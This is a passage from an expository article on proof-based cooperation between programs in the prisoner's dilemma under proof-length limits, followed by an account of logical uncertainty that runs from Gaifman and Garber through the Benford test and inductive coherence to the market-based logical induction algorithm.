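The answer may also depend on how proofs are written. Duclaux and colleagues arrange a proof as a tree and count every symbol at every step. Logicians can translate proofs between the standard formats with at most a polynomial change in length. Such a change doesn't affect whether a polynomial proof exists, but it could easily affect whether a proof fits within k symbols. Friedman wrote in a mailing-list post, *Goedel's Second*, that what is known about specific systems, "particularly with hard numbers", is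 rather unclear.

The choice of system can matter much more than the format. An agent that uses a stronger system, one that proves S consistent, can derive Con_S(n) by substitution in about log n symbols. In the other direction, Pudlák conjectures that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) if T proves S consistent. If so, an agent that reasons in PA would need a very high limit to prove that an opponent's proof search fails when the opponent uses a system that proves PA consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a similar problem for a sceptic who trusts only a weak system. If conjectures of this kind are right, any proof the sceptic accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

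Proving Pudlák's conjecture would also prove that P and NP are different, so a proof is probably far off. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats the conjecture as an assumption. Not every strengthening of S causes the difficulty. Pavel Hrubeš found that some systems S can be strengthened with a true axiom that S cannot prove, while S still has polynomial-length proofs that the stronger system has no short contradiction.

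### A program that defects against only one opponent

CupodBot(k) (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues devised CupodTrollBot(k), which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k), and cooperates otherwise.

FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are different programs, so for every k, CupodTrollBot(k) finds no proof that they are the same and cooperates with FairBot(k). FairBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. It can quickly prove that the two programs are different. But CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates because its search finds no proof that they are the same, and FairBot(k) needs a certificate to prove that the search fails.

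If we write C for "cooperate" and D for "defect", with FairBot's action first, there are two possible outcomes:

- If no certificate fits within FairBot's limit, the outcome is (D, C).
- If a certificate does fit, the outcome is (C, C).

Nobody knows which is right for large k. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if FairBot(k) finds its proof, S also has a proof of Con_S(n) with at most k plus a multiple of log² k symbols. Here n is less than k by only a multiple of log k. So anyone who showed that the two programs cooperate would also have shown that S can prove Con_S(n) in about n symbols.

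The difficulty comes from giving both programs the same limit. By Pudlák's upper bound, a FairBot whose limit is a suitable polynomial in k would find the certificate and cooperate with CupodTrollBot(k). The difficulty also depends on the troll's indirect method. If the troll directly compared its opponent's code with CupodBot's, FairBot could trace the comparison and would need no certificate.

Duclaux and colleagues assume in their tables that no certificate fits, and they repeat their main calculations with the opposite assumption. One calculation simulated 1,000 populations of eight programs, in which programs that scored above average became more common. The assumption affected two pairings: FairBot against DBot, and FairBot against the similar program EBot. Under the first assumption, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 959 did, and the other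 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. The unresolved question therefore makes little difference to the overall result in this example.

### PrudentBot and the stronger system

The same problem arises without length limits, in the design of PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would cooperate with FairBot and with itself but defect against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if both of these conditions hold:

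1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot meets the condition because it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent, which the added axiom rules out. Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation, as it does for two FairBots.

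PA alone could not prove the second condition for FairBot, because PA can never prove that a search without a length limit fails. Barasz and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself if it used PA for both conditions. They add that using an even stronger system for the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

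*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed as an open problem whether a PrudentBot with limits on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one, PrudentBot(k), which cooperates if it finds proofs of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Because S is sound, no opponent can exploit PrudentBot(k). For large k, it also defects against CooperateBot, as intended.

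PrudentBot(k) exists, but nobody has shown that this bounded version does what Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do. It may not cooperate with any of the programs it was meant to cooperate with, because it uses S for both conditions and so needs a certificate to show that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. If certificates fit within the limit, PrudentBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k), with CIMCIC(k) and with itself. If certificates don't fit, it defects against all three, and they defect against it.

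Duclaux and colleagues remark that with length limits, one can only raise the limit, not move to a stronger system. That is true of their programs, which all share one formal system, but a bounded PrudentBot that kept PA+1 for its second condition should avoid the problem. PA+1 has a single proof that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, and applying it to one particular k adds only about log k symbols. The proof would therefore fit easily within the length limit when k is large, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem could then be used to prove the first condition, that FairBot(k) cooperates with PrudentBot.

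### Exchanging the two actions

FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k) also seems to require a certificate. CupodBot cooperates by default, so to cooperate, FairBot has to prove that CupodBot's search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it and listed the question as Open Problem 3.

Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code, which suggests that the two programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the outcome would have to be (D, C), with FairBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating. They judged this argument "not quite valid" because the exchange leaves the proof checker itself unchanged. If the formal system treats the two actions differently, a sentence about cooperation might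 have a proof of k symbols while the matching sentence about defection needs k + 1.

Duclaux and colleagues made the argument valid by choosing a formal system that treats the actions alike. It has one constant for each action, and an axiom stating that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. They also included the version of this axiom with the two constants exchanged. The axioms of PA don't mention the actions. Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

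Duclaux and colleagues also had to change how sentences refer to programs. A sentence of arithmetic normally identifies a program by a code number, which stays the same when the two action constants swap places. So they gave a program and its mirror image the same code number, and included the two constants in each program's name to show which of the pair it refers to. Swapping the constants then swaps the names of FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k).

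The outcome now follows in a few steps:

1. FairBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)".
2. Exchanging the actions turns this sentence into "FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is the sentence that CupodBot(k) tries to prove.
3. Each proof of one sentence corresponds to an equally long proof of the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible because S is sound.
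5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, whereas results based on the bounded version of Löb's theorem hold only above some unknown threshold. The proof relies on the soundness of S, which we can assume from outside, so neither program has to certify that the other's search fails. The proof also shows that FairBot could not have found a certificate. The sentence "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" is true, but like "AntiBot(k) defects", it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

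The same argument shows that any program and its mirror image take opposite actions against each other. For example, the mirror image of CIMCIC(k) is DIMDID(k), which defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. CIMCIC is unexploitable, so it must defect and DIMDID must cooperate. The argument requires both programs to have the same limit and to use a formal system with this symmetry, so it doesn't settle the problem for every system that Critch and colleagues had in mind.

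The game between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k), which are not mirror images of each other, is another of the open problems and remains unsolved. Duclaux and colleagues reduced it to two questions about proofs of at most k symbols. If CIMCIC can prove that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Showing that either proof exists would again show that S can prove Con_S(n) in about n symbols.

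## Why ordinary probability cannot express doubt about a computation

Nobody has proved whether CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k) cooperate for large k. Someone who had to bet on the outcome would want to give it an intermediate probability, but the ordinary rules of probability allow only 0 or 1.

Those rules apply to a function P that gives each sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to a formal system if it meets two conditions:

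- If the system proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the system proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These rules imply that P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1, and that if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves what any halting program outputs, because the execution trace is a proof. A probability assignment P that is coherent with respect to PA therefore gives probability 1 to the true statement about the output and 0 to every false one, however long the trace is. P can give a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore think of coherence as the state a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

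### Betting at even odds on a digit of π

Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is even, but an agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "the digit is odd" and tries to keep the other rules. PA proves "if the digit is odd, then 0 = 1", because it refutes "the digit is odd". By the rule about implications, "0 = 1" must be at least as probable as "the digit is odd", so the agent should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 0 = 1. But "0 = 1" is the negation of a theorem, so by the same rules its probability is 0 and the ticket is worth nothing.

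An article on the forum LessWrong gives a more dramatic version, in which someone offers the agent a bet on the digit. The agent gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, although one of them is false. A false mathematical statement implies everything, including that the agent will win $1 billion, so the bet seems to be worth at least $500 million. But the false statement also implies that the agent will lose $1 billion, so the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. To keep the probability of 1/2, the agent has to give up one of the other rules.

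### No program can compute a coherent probability

One might accept that the only right answers are 0 and 1, and hope for a program that calculates them. A diagonal argument like the one against general shortcuts rules this out. Suppose a program could calculate some coherent P to any desired accuracy. Then a programmer could write a program D that does the following:

1. Obtain D's own source code by quining.
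2. Calculate P("D outputs 1") to within 1/4.
3. Output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

D always halts, so P("D outputs 1") must be 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if D outputs 0. If D outputs 1, the estimate is at least 3/4, which would make D output 0. If D outputs 0, the estimate is at most 1/4, which would make D output 1. So no program can compute such estimates, however much time it has. The argument applies to any consistent system that can trace the steps of a program.

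### Gaifman's condition

In his 1964 framework, Haim Gaifman showed that every coherent probability P is a weighted mixture of complete extensions of PA. A complete extension is a consistent set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence, contains either it or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. The extensions all agree about programs that halt, and differ only on sentences that PA leaves undecided.

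Gaifman also proposed that the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that every number up to n has it. A matching condition covers claims that there exists a number with the property. These conditions are reasonable if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Under the condition, Goldbach's conjecture must have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if PA can't decide it. For each n, PA can prove or refute the claim that every even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes, so that claim has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The condition sets the conjecture's probability to the limit of these probabilities as n grows, which is 1 if every even number passes and 0 if there is a counterexample.

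Mercier and colleagues extended this reasoning to sentences with any number of quantifiers. Under Gaifman's condition, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. Such a P cannot be computed, or even defined in arithmetic, which is a much weaker requirement. For example, a formula of arithmetic can specify which programs halt, although no program can decide this in every case. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can specify which sentences of arithmetic are true, and if P were definable, "P(φ) = 1" would be such a formula.

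In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir applied the framework to science by adding symbols for observations to the language of arithmetic. They knew the resulting probabilities could not be fully defined, so they counted a probability as definable if a formula specifies its values for simple observation sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, which was to express more complex hypotheses.

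Dropping the condition doesn't solve the problem by itself. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition still follows from Gaifman and Snir's other axioms, because those axioms assume that the ordinary numbers are the only ones. So Mercier and colleagues also replaced truth with provability in the axioms, which gives the definition of coherence above.

Arithmetic can define probabilities of this weaker kind. One way is to go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it. Assigning 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest is coherent but expresses no doubt. Mercier and colleagues obtain values between 0 and 1 by averaging several such assignments that start from different assumptions about the observations.

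An algorithm can approach these values by revising its estimates forever, but it cannot compute them. It can't even produce lower bounds that rise towards the right value for every sentence, because lower bounds for P(¬φ) would give upper bounds for P(φ), and together they would make P computable. So in general, nobody can tell how close an estimate is. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where scientists also rely on results about limits but usually know how fast an estimate converges.

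One proposal is to allow for "impossible worlds", in which some mathematical facts are different. Another is to require only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. Both ideas draw on older attempts by philosophers to weaken the rules of probability.

### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

The usual argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices for bets. Anyone whose prices are incoherent will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. In 1967 Hacking proposed counting only the worlds the bettor has not yet ruled out. Someone who hasn't calculated a digit of π can't rule out that it is odd or that it is even, so betting on its parity at even odds doesn't guarantee a loss in all of those worlds. A calculation rules out worlds just as an observation does. A person's probabilities therefore have to respect the consequences of their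 beliefs only once they have worked those consequences out.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objected that making coherence depend on what people know about logic leaves little of the mathematical structure of probability. It also brings in the notion of knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define. On a more recent account, which avoids that notion, a world counts as possible until the person's own observation or reasoning excludes it. This account also explains why a person who skips an easy calculation before a large bet deserves criticism, since I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But the complaint about structure remains, because someone who has worked out nothing about a digit of π could still assign a 99% probability to its being a 7 without breaking any rule.

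Garber's own proposal came from a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If the evidence e already has probability 1, then P(h | e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h, and the evidence cannot support the new theory. Garber answered that Einstein gained confidence by discovering that the theory implied the evidence, which a logically omniscient physicist would already have known.

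To allow for such discoveries, Garber treats "A implies B" as a single unit whose inner structure the probability function ignores. It can then have any probability, even if logic settles whether it is true. Garber adds one constraint:

P(B | A and "A implies B") = 1

Garber proved that a probability function can satisfy this constraint and still give every sentence of the form "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction, in which case the sentence gets 0.

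Suppose a physicist gives a theory a probability of 20%, and thinks it has a 60% chance of implying the evidence if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. When they discover that the theory implies the evidence, Bayes' rule raises its probability to one third. If the 60% and 30% were swapped, the same discovery would lower it to about 11%. Garber's constraint permits both results because it holds automatically once the evidence is certain, so the support for the theory comes entirely from the probabilities the physicist started with.

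Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties, and that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence. Some successors also cover theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) finds these successors either unsound or poorly motivated.

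Garber's method has a more basic limitation when applied to programs. An agent can treat "this program outputs 1" as a unit and give it a probability of 1/2, but the method gives the agent no way to use the program's code to choose a better number or to connect the output to that of a similar program.

Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 with a proposal for reasoners with limited resources. It assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, and applies the rules of probability only to implications that can be derived within that set. If the set contains "the digit is odd", "the digit is even" and the statement that exactly one of these is true, the probabilities of the first two must add up to 1. Calculating the digit requires a vast number of sentences outside the set, so the first two can each have a probability of 1/2.

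This keeps more structure than Hacking's proposal, but the result depends on which sentences the set contains. Adding a few sentences may complete a derivation and make the old probabilities unacceptable, and the rules for the original set do not determine what the new probabilities should be.

### Coherence that comes too late

Garber also considered treating coherence as a goal, so that people may be incoherent now as long as they become more coherent as they learn. He rejected this idea because it gives almost no guidance on what anyone should believe before reaching the goal.

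The same problem arises for algorithms. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed studying algorithms that revise their probabilities in rounds and become coherent in the limit. Let M_n(φ) be the probability that such an algorithm M assigns to φ in round n. Each M_n(φ) is computable, and it can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even when φ is about a program that halts.

But an algorithm can be coherent in the limit and useless until then. Consider the program that applies a hash function 10^30 times. An algorithm could assign a probability of 99.9% to "the last bit is 1" for the 30 trillion years the program needs, then switch to 0 or 1 once the result is available. Its limit would still be coherent. Demski required M_n to give 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols, but this does not help, because the algorithm may still find no proof until it has run the program.

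### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a test of whether an algorithm gives sensible probabilities before it can calculate the answer. It uses numbers written with arrows, where each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation:

- 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below.

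The test is to assign a probability to the claim that the first digit of the number with n arrows is a 1. The claim is false for one arrow and for two. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know whether it is true for three.

All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits follow Benford's law: the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1, this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 begin with a 1, the smallest being 19,683. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities approach log₁₀(2) as n grows and it runs within a time limit too short to calculate the digits.

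A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalised the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin to any fast program. Such a program, W, may pick out any part of the sequence where it expects true sentences to be unusually common or rare. Let r be the proportion of true sentences among the first m that W picks, and k the length of W in bits. The sequence counts as coin-like with probability p if, for some constant c, every W and every m from 3 upwards satisfy

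|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

The right-hand side shrinks about as slowly as the fluctuations of a real coin. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will find apparent patterns by luck. Nobody has proved that the first digits of the arrow numbers behave like coin flips in this sense, but Garrabrant and colleagues assume it.

They also gave an algorithm that passes the general test. To assign a probability to a sentence, it uses short programs that pick out groups of sentences including that one. For each group, it counts the earlier members it can already prove or refute and calculates the proportion that are true. It then chooses the probability that best fits all these frequencies. It gives more weight to simple groups and large samples, so that a coincidence in a small group does not outweigh a steady frequency in a large one.

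When the algorithm is given longer and longer versions of a sentence, made by adding "not not", its probabilities also approach 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the probabilities converge for a sentence that set theory, which is much stronger than PA, cannot decide. They also left open whether any algorithm can both pass the general test and become coherent in the limit.

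### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* approaches the problem from the other side, by strengthening coherence in the limit. It considers lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out quickly, reaching φ_n after a number of steps polynomial in n. An algorithm M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. The probability M gives to a contradiction approaches 0.
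2. If each sentence on such a list provably implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If three such lists always provably have exactly one true sentence in the nth position, the sum of the three probabilities in round n approaches 1.

M must now assign φ_n a probability in round n, so it cannot always wait for a proof before giving a sensible answer. Suppose the list of φ_n contains only theorems and the other two lists contain only contradictions. Condition 3 then applies, and because the contradictions' probabilities approach 0, M_n(φ_n) must approach 1. This holds even if the length of the theorems' shortest proofs grows faster than exponentially.

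For example, let φ_n be "the program that multiplies by 7 outputs 1 after 4 · 10^n rounds". The sentences are quick to write and all true, but each run takes ten times as long as the one before. For all large enough n, an inductively coherent algorithm must give φ_n a high probability in the algorithm's nth round. It must also be coherent in the limit, because a list can repeat one sentence forever.

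Garrabrant and colleagues constructed such an algorithm by modifying Demski's. It generates programs at random, with short ones more likely, and reads their output as lists of claims. In round n, it accepts a list if it finds no proof of length up to 2^n that the list contradicts the claims it has already accepted. The probability of φ is the chance that this process accepts φ. The process will almost certainly eventually generate a short program that writes only theorems, and that program's claims will then pass every check.

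The guarantee concerns the number of rounds, and a single round may take exponential time or longer. It also doesn't limit how long M may take to recognise a given pattern.

Inductive coherence also doesn't guarantee the obvious probability of 10% for each possible value of a digit of π. For large n, the probabilities that M assigns in round n to the ten sentences "the 10^n-th digit of π is 0" through "the 10^n-th digit of π is 9" must add up to nearly 1, because exactly one of the sentences is provably true. But they don't have to be equal, so M might give 7 a probability of 90%. The algorithm that passes the Benford test can learn such frequencies, but nobody had shown that its probabilities are consistent with the provable relations between sentences. *Logical Induction*, which appeared later in 2016, achieved both with a single algorithm that treats probabilities as market prices.

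## Logical induction: prices for sentences not yet proved

We can judge probabilities before any proof is available by asking whether someone could make money betting against them. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, takes this approach and treats probabilities as prices. An algorithm that gives the sentence φ a probability of 0.7 must buy and sell shares in φ at 70 cents each, and a share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

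The usual betting argument for coherence lets the bettor use any logical fact, even one nobody has had time to work out, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only betting strategies that a program can compute fairly quickly.

### The market and its traders

The market runs for infinitely many days. Each day, a theorem prover adds finitely many theorems to a public list. For Peano arithmetic (PA), the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. On day n, the algorithm also sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ.

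A trader is a program that issues orders to buy or sell shares. Its orders can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones, but it must produce its orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can change an order only slightly. For example, a trader cannot buy one share at every price below 50 cents and none at 50 cents, but it can reduce its order gradually from one share at 49 cents to none at 50.

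While some sentences are neither proved nor disproved, a trader's shares have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader a possible net worth, which is its cash plus the value of its shares under that labelling.

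A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all permitted labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and the total profit grows without limit.

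A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every permitted labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### Betting on distant digits of π

Let φ_n be the sentence "digit number 10^n of π is a 7". A program can write this sentence quickly, but no known method finds the digit in a time polynomial in n. Suppose that on day n the market always sells φ_n for 4 cents. A trader could then do the following:

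1. On day n, buy one share of φ_n if it costs less than 8 cents and none if it costs more than 9. In between, buy a fraction of a share, such as half a share at 8.5 cents.
2. Never hold more than one share in total whose digit is still unknown.

After 1,000 purchases at 4 cents, the trader has spent $40. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it receives about $100, for a profit of about $60. Each further purchase adds 6 cents on average, so the possible gains have no limit.

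Step 2 limits the trader's losses. Without it, the trader might buy a share every day while all the digits are unknown. Some permitted labelling could make all those shares worthless, so the possible loss would grow forever. With step 2, the trader can lose at most 9 cents on shares whose digits are unknown. It may also lose money in an early run of bad luck, but this loss is finite if the frequency of 7s among its purchases approaches one tenth.

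Another trader can sell φ_n when it costs more than 11 cents. Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, so P_n(φ_n) must eventually stay between about 9 and 11 cents. Repeating the argument with thresholds closer to 10 cents shows that P_n(φ_n) approaches 1/10. P_n(φ_n) is the price on day n, long before anyone has computed the digit. Once the theorem prover finds the digit, the price of φ_n moves to 0 or 1.

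The result assumes that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in every infinite selection that such a trader could make, even one that depends on the market's prices. Nobody has proved this for π. If some fast rule could pick out places where 7s are more common, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect that. A logical inductor's prices approach the true frequency for any sequence of sentences that looks random in this sense, including sequences like the one in the Benford test.

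The trader makes money extremely slowly. Suppose the theorem prover settles digit number m on day m. If the trader buys φ_3 on day 3, it must wait until day 1,000 for the result. It then buys φ_1000 and must wait until day 10^1000. Spreading the same budget over many small purchases would be faster, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs simple. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the price takes to get close to 1/10.

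### What the prices must eventually get right

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. The price of every sentence φ in a logical inductor therefore converges to a limit, P_∞(φ).

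These limits are coherent. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60. A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payments on these shares cancel in every permitted labelling, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can do the same every day.

If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price approached 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but own ever more shares. Some permitted labelling always makes φ true, so the trader's possible net worth would have no upper limit. The trader never collects this money, but possible gains count towards exploitation as well as certain ones.

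The price of "PA is consistent" therefore never reaches 1, although the sentence is true. This violates Gaifman's condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both satisfy that condition and be coherent in the limit.

#### Patterns that are hard to prove

Prices can also become accurate long before the relevant proofs appear. Suppose a fast program writes a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however quickly their proofs get longer. The argument is the same as for the digits of π, with a frequency of 1 in place of 1/10.

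For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though PA can't prove that it always does. PA can still prove it for any particular input by tracing the run. For large n, a logical inductor therefore gives a price close to 1 on day n to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 must also add up to nearly 1, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three.

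The same holds for any linear relation that a fast program can write down. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while nobody knows which three are true. These results imply the earlier standard, inductive coherence, and are much stronger.

They also apply to whether programs halt. If a fast program lists programs that all halt, the price on day n of "program n halts" approaches 1, however long the programs run. If none of the listed programs halts, PA may be unable to prove this, but for any computable function f, the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" still approaches 0.

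A proof search is also a program, so prices can partly replace failure certificates. For any computable f, the price on day n of the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction using at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. PA can prove each of these claims, so the result about lists of theorems applies. The same is true of the corresponding claims about any stronger consistent system, even if PA's proofs of those claims are as long as Pudlák conjectures.

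Levine suggests using these prices when a program has to judge an unfamiliar opponent before it can prove what the opponent will do. The unsolved game between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k) is a good example. For each k, PA can settle whether both programs cooperate by tracing their runs. The price on day k of "both cooperate" approaches 1 if they both cooperate for all large k, and 0 if, for all large k, they don't both cooperate. In either case, the prices would indicate the right answer from some day on, but we can't tell from the theorem when that day comes.

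#### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements they call 80% likely turn out to be true. A logical inductor has a similar property on any quickly generated list of sentences that PA can prove or disprove. Among the sentences that cost about 80 cents on their own day (day n for the nth sentence), if the proportion of true ones converges, it converges to about 80%. If it converged to 70% instead, a trader could sell shares in these sentences and make an average of 10 cents on each.

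Calibration alone is easy to fake, because someone who has called too many false statements 80% likely can improve their record by also calling some obvious truths 80% likely. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove that the average price matches the proportion of truths in every infinite selection of the sentences that a trader could make, provided that proportion converges. This means no trader can find a lasting bias in the prices.

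The proportion doesn't always converge. Suppose sentence 1 says that some distant digit of π is even, sentences 2 to 11 all say the same of a second digit, sentences 12 to 111 of a third, and so on. While a digit is unpredictable, 50 cents is a sensible price for each sentence about it. But each block of sentences is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a block, its digit determines whether most of the sentences so far are true. The theorem then guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to near 0. If a fast program can check each result before the market prices the next selected sentence, the average error does converge to 0.

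#### Prices of claims about prices

The market's prices are computable, so sentences of PA can describe them. One such sentence is "the price of φ_n on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". A trader can see the day's prices, so it could profit if the market gave this sentence a low price when it was true or a high price when it was false. As n grows, the sentence's price therefore approaches $1 when it is true and $0 when it is false, except when the price of φ_n is within a shrinking margin around 60 or 70 cents.

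A sentence can also refer to its own price. Let χ_n be the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise, the share is worth nothing. No price is exactly right, but a logical inductor's price for χ_n on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no polynomial-time trader can reliably predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

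Continuity makes this possible, because a continuous strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. A discontinuous strategy could buy a whole share at any price below 50 cents and sell a whole share at 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price.

Today's price for φ is also approximately the average later price implied by the market's current prices. If φ cost 30 cents today and the implied average for next month were 50 cents, a trader could buy now and sell later. A related theorem is, roughly, that the market's probability for φ, given that φ's price will later be above 95 cents, is at least 95%.

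This is a weaker form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for formal systems. A logical inductor can rely on its later prices in most cases, but not for sentences like χ_n. If it learned that the price of χ_n would be exactly 50 cents, it should conclude that χ_n is false.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. It combines all possible traders into one trading firm, then chooses prices at which the firm cannot make a significant profit.

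1. The algorithm lists every pair consisting of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program fails to produce a valid order within its limit on some day, the algorithm treats its order as empty. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. For every trader and every whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars in any permitted labelling.
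3. The firm adds up all these orders after multiplying those of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so the firm runs only finitely many traders on any one day.
4. The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's orders for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any labelling.

If some trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2, so the firm would also exploit the market. But step 4 limits the firm's total gains to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds $1. Therefore no trader exploits the market.

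Suitable prices always exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose the algorithm starts with any set of prices and adds to each one the number of shares of that sentence the firm would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This adjustment is continuous because the orders are, so by the theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

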